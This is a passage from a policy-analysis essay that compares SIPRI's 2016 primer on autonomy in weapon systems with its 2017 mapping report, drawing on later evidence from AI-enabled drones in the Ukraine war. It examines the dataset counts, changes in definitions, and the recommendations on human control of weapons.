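Boulanin's forecast about weapons held for some years, until the war in Ukraine. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Russian drones with AI modules for recognising targets and steering the final approach came into wide use between 2022 and 2024. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian attack drone that identifies and selects targets by itself. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, the drones in one Ukrainian raid also used AI to find and strike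 aircraft after losing their radio signal. At that point, a report by the Institute for the Study of War still found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* was reporting that autonomous attack drones were "pummeling" Russian supply lines.

Several of the technical limits of 2016 have also eased. WhoWhatWhy reports that a drone system from the Ukrainian manufacturer The Fourth Law can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This makes them less vulnerable to jamming, which Boulanin considered a difficulty. Boulanin also worried about a lack of training data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'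 to be used*, reports that in June 2026 the company Enabled Intelligence was preparing to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine.

It's less clear how often a drone carries out the whole attack alone. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet navigated, detected, selected and struck without a pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found great progress in partial autonomy, but human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack. An expert in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes navigation and target recognition as separate "pieces of autonomy" at the front, which fits Boulanin's advice to look at each function. In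 *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026), McAuliffe still called the drones in use semi-autonomous, but thought hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones plausible within a few years.

There may already have been an exception. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Even if the story is true, it is little evidence of progress in target recognition, because a drone that attacks everything it finds in an area, like a landmine, doesn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian.

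Armies seem to have fielded target-recognition software before engineers solved verification. To prove that a network always recognises a tank, engineers would need a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in every light and from every angle, and nobody has one. Armies probably accepted the software without such proof because of jamming. A drone that loses contact with its pilot will probably miss, so even unreliable guidance for the last few seconds is an improvement. Boulanin treated verification as a barrier that engineers would have to remove first, but an army at war can decide to accept the risk. He worried more about weapons that go on learning after deployment. That concern remains largely untested, since training on recorded footage is offline learning.

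Boulanin doubted that a programmer could model every combination of events on city streets. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have had trouble at construction zones, but they evidently didn't need a complete model to go into service.

The primer's account of speech is out of date. Boulanin wrote that machines could not understand complex spoken phrases or keep track of the subject of a conversation. Ordinary voice assistants built on large language models now do both.

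### Cheap weapons and terrorists

Boulanin's third recommendation was to take seriously the risk that terrorists or criminals would build cheap autonomous weapons. He considered the barriers to entry "very low" because most components were sold commercially and the main limit was programmers' ingenuity.

This is consistent with his account of how hard autonomy is on a battlefield, because the hard part is telling legitimate targets from everything else, and a group that wants to kill indiscriminately doesn't need to do that. The war has since shown how much damage cheap drones can do. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* argues that their low cost and versatility make terrorists more likely to obtain them. A treaty that binds only states would do little to prevent this, although states could still restrict the sale of parts and software.

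## How the primer became the 2017 mapping report

SIPRI began its project on autonomy in weapons in February 2016. It planned four working papers, followed by a final report in early 2017. In the primer's preface, Boulanin argued that it was too early to design ways of monitoring or controlling autonomous weapons, because people first needed to understand the technology, the weapons already in use and the pressures for and against more autonomy.

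The primer covered the technology, and SIPRI's companion paper of the same month looked at who was developing it. The other two papers were supposed to cover what existing weapons could do and the politics of adopting autonomy. Those subjects became chapters 3 and 4 of the final report, which SIPRI published in November 2017, as the GGE opened its first meeting in Geneva. By then the number of states calling for a pre-emptive ban had risen from nine to 19. Boulanin wrote the report with Maaike Verbruggen, who had helped collect data for the primer as a research assistant.

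### What changed in the text

Chapter 2 of the 2017 report is largely a lightly revised version of the primer. The plain definition of autonomy and the examples of the landmine, the vacuum cleaner and the Meteor missile reappear, mostly word for word. Boulanin and Verbruggen renamed the two kinds of control system, changing "reflex-based" to "reactive" and "optimization-based" to "deliberative".

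The mapping report also corrects the primer's footnote that had cited Mindell's book for Williams's definition of an autonomous system. Its version of the British definition now includes the remark about "an autonomous unmanned aircraft", which is further evidence that Williams was repeating the ministry's words. It takes this definition from a doctrine publication of August 2017, so the ministry was still using its demanding standard six years after introducing it.

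The 2017 report dropped Canada's definition without explanation, although the definition's emphasis on the mission and the environment was close to SIPRI's own view. The primer had included battlefield intelligence among the "critical functions", but the 2017 glossary limits the term to selecting and attacking targets, as the Red Cross does. This change was sensible because delegates in Geneva were already using the Red Cross's meaning.

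The glossary distinguishes an autonomous system from an automated one by its ability to choose between courses of action, based on its "understanding of the world, itself and the situation". A Harpy would hardly meet that definition, yet elsewhere Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it as operating in complete autonomy. They are using the plain definition there, and readers who apply the glossary's definition to their statistics will misinterpret them.

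Boulanin and Verbruggen removed a contradiction from the primer's discussion of surveillance. The primer had suggested that computer vision was "arguably" good enough to pick out suspicious behaviour in drone footage, but it also said that such software understood little. They kept the more pessimistic view and added that, as of October 2017, no deployed system could detect such behaviour.

A new passage on bottlenecks explains why robots did badly in unfamiliar places. Computers were excellent at deduction, applying general rules to particular cases, but had great difficulty inferring a general rule from a single case. They needed many similar examples, so a robot couldn't easily apply its experience to a new situation. Heavy, short-lived batteries were another obstacle.

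The primer mentioned the shortage of training data only briefly. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain why it was so serious for target recognition. The software has to learn what a target looks like in different weather and against different backgrounds, and developers often lacked pictures of targets in these conditions, especially of people. Where pictures existed, they were often classified, so researchers in companies, governments and universities couldn't share them.

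### SIPRI's dataset

The primer surveyed what engineers could build in each of its five task areas. Chapter 3 of the 2017 report replaces that survey with a count of the systems that armed forces had or were developing. As of April 2017, the dataset contained 381 systems: 175 armed, 195 unarmed and 11 whose status was unclear. SIPRI included unarmed robots partly because someone might arm them later.

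SIPRI concentrated on twelve large arms producers: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. It relied on open sources, including industry guides, interviews and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system, but often could not, and they colour-coded the information by reliability. They did not intend the dataset to be comprehensive.

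Many systems had autonomous functions in more than one area:

| Area | Systems with autonomous functions |
|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 |
| Targeting | 154 |
| Intelligence | 56 |
| Interoperability | 55 |
| Health management | 42 |

The mobility figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the systems that reportedly navigated by themselves were just following coordinates that a person had entered. The health management figure may be too low, since articles and sales brochures seldom mention such functions.

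Boulanin and Verbruggen divide the 154 systems with targeting functions according to what people still had to do:

- 49 could attack without the direct involvement of a human operator.
- 50 used target recognition as a decision aid, and a person decided whether to attack.
- 31 also used it as a decision aid, but it was unclear whether they could attack by themselves. Most of these were air defences.
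- 24 were not known to be armed, and typically found targets for other weapons or for commanders.

The appendix's tables list the same total of 49 weapons capable of "autonomous engagement": 19 air defences, 17 systems that protect armoured vehicles, three sentry guns, nine loitering weapons and Taranis, a British combat drone then under development. This fits the finding that weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive.

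But the count of 49 covers designs, whether or not they were in service. Five of the nine loitering weapons had been cancelled, and only seven of the 17 vehicle-protection systems were in use. Two of the sentry guns, the South Korean SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, don't seem to belong on the list because, according to chapter 3, both reportedly left the firing to an operator. The SGR-A1 had also been retired.

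The primer named the Goalkeeper and Iron Dome as systems that attack without direct human involvement, but neither is in the 2017 report's table of air defences that can do so. The Netherlands, which developed the Goalkeeper, was not one of the twelve countries. Iron Dome may be among the 31 unclear cases.

According to a footnote on the sentence about the 49 weapons, open sources could not show whether target recognition was connected to automatic firing. If that applied to the 49 weapons, it would undermine the whole count. The footnote is probably misplaced, because it makes much more sense as a comment on the 31 unclear cases.

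The 2017 report also counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, 63 of which had more than one type. The primer had counted at least 30 countries with missile and rocket defences. Ownership surely didn't triple in a year, and the caption to the 2017 map refers to "automatic" or "semi-automatic" systems, which suggests a wider category. In their conclusions, Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the 89 as countries that "have deployed or are developing" defensive weapons able to find and attack targets autonomously. The statement that the 89 already had automatic air defences is safer, because chapter 3 presents it as the direct result of the count.

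### Loitering weapons and the missing missiles

Only four loitering weapons in operation, all Israeli, could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously after launch: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K "Kingfisher". The original Harpy always works this way. The other three also have a mode in which an operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, and their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacking air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, where the weapon hit six targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

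This part of the 2017 report also corrects the primer, which listed three loitering munitions among its examples of existing weapons. Two of them, the American LOCAAS and the German TARES, never got beyond research and development. Boulanin and Verbruggen say such programmes were cancelled partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it couldn't control at all times.

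The largest gap in the dataset is guided munitions, such as missiles, torpedoes and sensor-fused shells. Three of the seven weapon types in the primer's table are guided munitions. SIPRI left them out mainly because mapping them would have been "a study in itself". Boulanin and Verbruggen add that most guided munitions pursue only a target that a person has already assigned, so it is debatable whether they are autonomous weapons.

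That argument doesn't work for Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, which they discuss in the same chapter. An operator can give the missile a search area and a type of target, and it then searches that area for armoured vehicles by itself. They write that it functions "very much like loitering weapons" in this respect and that it was already operational. Their description of the missile contradicts one of their main findings, that loitering weapons were the only "offensive" type known to find and attack targets autonomously.

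Including missiles that select targets would have raised the number of autonomous weapons and, because missiles are mostly for attacking, made these weapons look less defensive overall. SIPRI also excluded loitering weapons that fly for less than half an hour, such as the American Switchblade. The finding that autonomous weapons are "mostly defensive" is probably right for the systems SIPRI counted, but it can't be extended to all the weapons that armed forces had in 2017.

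### From four takeaways to eight recommendations

The primer ends with four "takeaways" for diplomats, although its text announces three. All four reappear among the eight recommendations of 2017, and the companion paper on innovation supplied two more:

| Recommendation of 2017 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| 1. Discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS | Primer |
| 2. Study human control instead of "full" autonomy | None |
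| 3. Look beyond targeting | Primer |
| 4. Demystify machine learning | Primer |
| 5. Use case studies | None |
| 6. Exchange experience with civilian industry | Innovation paper |
| 7. Avoid inhibiting civilian innovation | Innovation paper |
| 8. Prevent terrorists and criminals from turning civilian technology into weapons | Both papers |

Some of the earlier advice became more specific. On machine learning, Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest examining how deep learning in target-recognition software would affect states' legal reviews of new weapons. On terrorism, they mention export controls and safeguards that would let a company deactivate its product.

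Recommendation 7 responds to governments' fear that a treaty would hold back civilian technology. Basic research in AI and robotics is often the same for civilian and military purposes, and the two usually diverge only when engineers develop a product for a particular user. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore advise states to focus any controls on this late stage. This is reasonable for weapons that armies commission, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist from converting a shop-bought drone, so Recommendation 8 needs separate measures.

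The case for consulting industry is that carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and makers of medical robots also have to test autonomous machines and decide how people should control them. One example is a scale for self-driving vehicles, from complete driver control to full autonomy. Although the report objects to general labels for whole weapons, the scale partly fits the functional approach because it measures who performs one task, driving.

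Boulanin and Verbruggen propose loitering weapons and swarms of small drones as case studies. Delegates could vary the area, the loitering time and the operator's role, and ask when using a loitering weapon would become unlawful or morally unacceptable. This exercise would include the circumstances of an attack, which a list of functions leaves out.

Swarms are harder to control because one person can't direct every machine. In a 2016 exercise, the US Navy had a single operator supervise 13 boats that worked together to identify and surround a vessel. Boulanin and Verbruggen take several possible arrangements from Paul Scharre. An operator could write a detailed plan for the swarm, or set a goal and let the swarm work out how to achieve it. Several people could also divide the work, with one approving high-risk actions. The primer had only raised the question of what human control of a large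 swarm would mean, so these options were an advance, though nobody had yet shown which would work in combat.

### From "full" autonomy to human control

In the most important addition, Recommendation 2, Boulanin and Verbruggen urge the GGE to ask how autonomy changes "the nature, location and timing" of human decisions, and what control people should keep. SIPRI also emphasised this point in its statement launching the report, quoting Boulanin as saying that the UN talks should focus on "the impact of autonomy on human control".

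Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that no weapon will ever be "fully" autonomous, because people will always write its programming and limit its freedom of action at some level. This is true but proves very little, since people also design landmines and decide where to put them, and nobody would say that this gives them enough control over who steps on one. Boulanin and Verbruggen themselves call one mode of the Harop "fully autonomous", so the phrase evidently has a useful meaning.

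They also argue that armed forces don't necessarily want full autonomy. Their main evidence is the Pentagon's stated aim of complementing human decisions, though they acknowledge that no other military had set out such a clear policy. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, gives some further support. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and shoot intruders by itself. Prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, every customer was using that mode. But these buyers were guarding air bases and other fixed sites, and armies facing jamming in Ukraine have had much more reason to let the software finish an attack.

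The recommendation is sound even if both arguments are weak, because approving each shot is only one way for a person to control a weapon, and some weapons leave no time for it. A system that protects a tank may have to react in milliseconds. One that takes 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. The crew can't approve each interception, but they can decide whether to switch the system on while civilians or their own infantry are nearby.

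Human approval can also fail when there is time for it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew thought it was a combat aircraft descending to attack. A rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented this, because people made the decision to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can cause problems if operators are badly trained or the display is too complex to use under pressure.

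At the launch, Verbruggen gave a different reason for keeping people in charge, saying that the limits of current technology meant they had to be the "arbiter of targeting decisions". That was a fair judgement in 2017, but it becomes less persuasive as target recognition improves. The legal argument is more durable, because a commander must still judge proportionality even if software gets better at recognising tanks.

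SIPRI returned to the question with the Red Cross in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), with Boulanin as lead author. The report describes practical ways to keep control. An army can restrict a weapon's targets and the area and time in which it operates. It can also use barriers or warnings to keep civilians away, or make sure that someone can supervise the weapon and intervene. These measures give diplomats something more definite to negotiate over than "meaningful human control", and the GGE's later draft contains similar limits.
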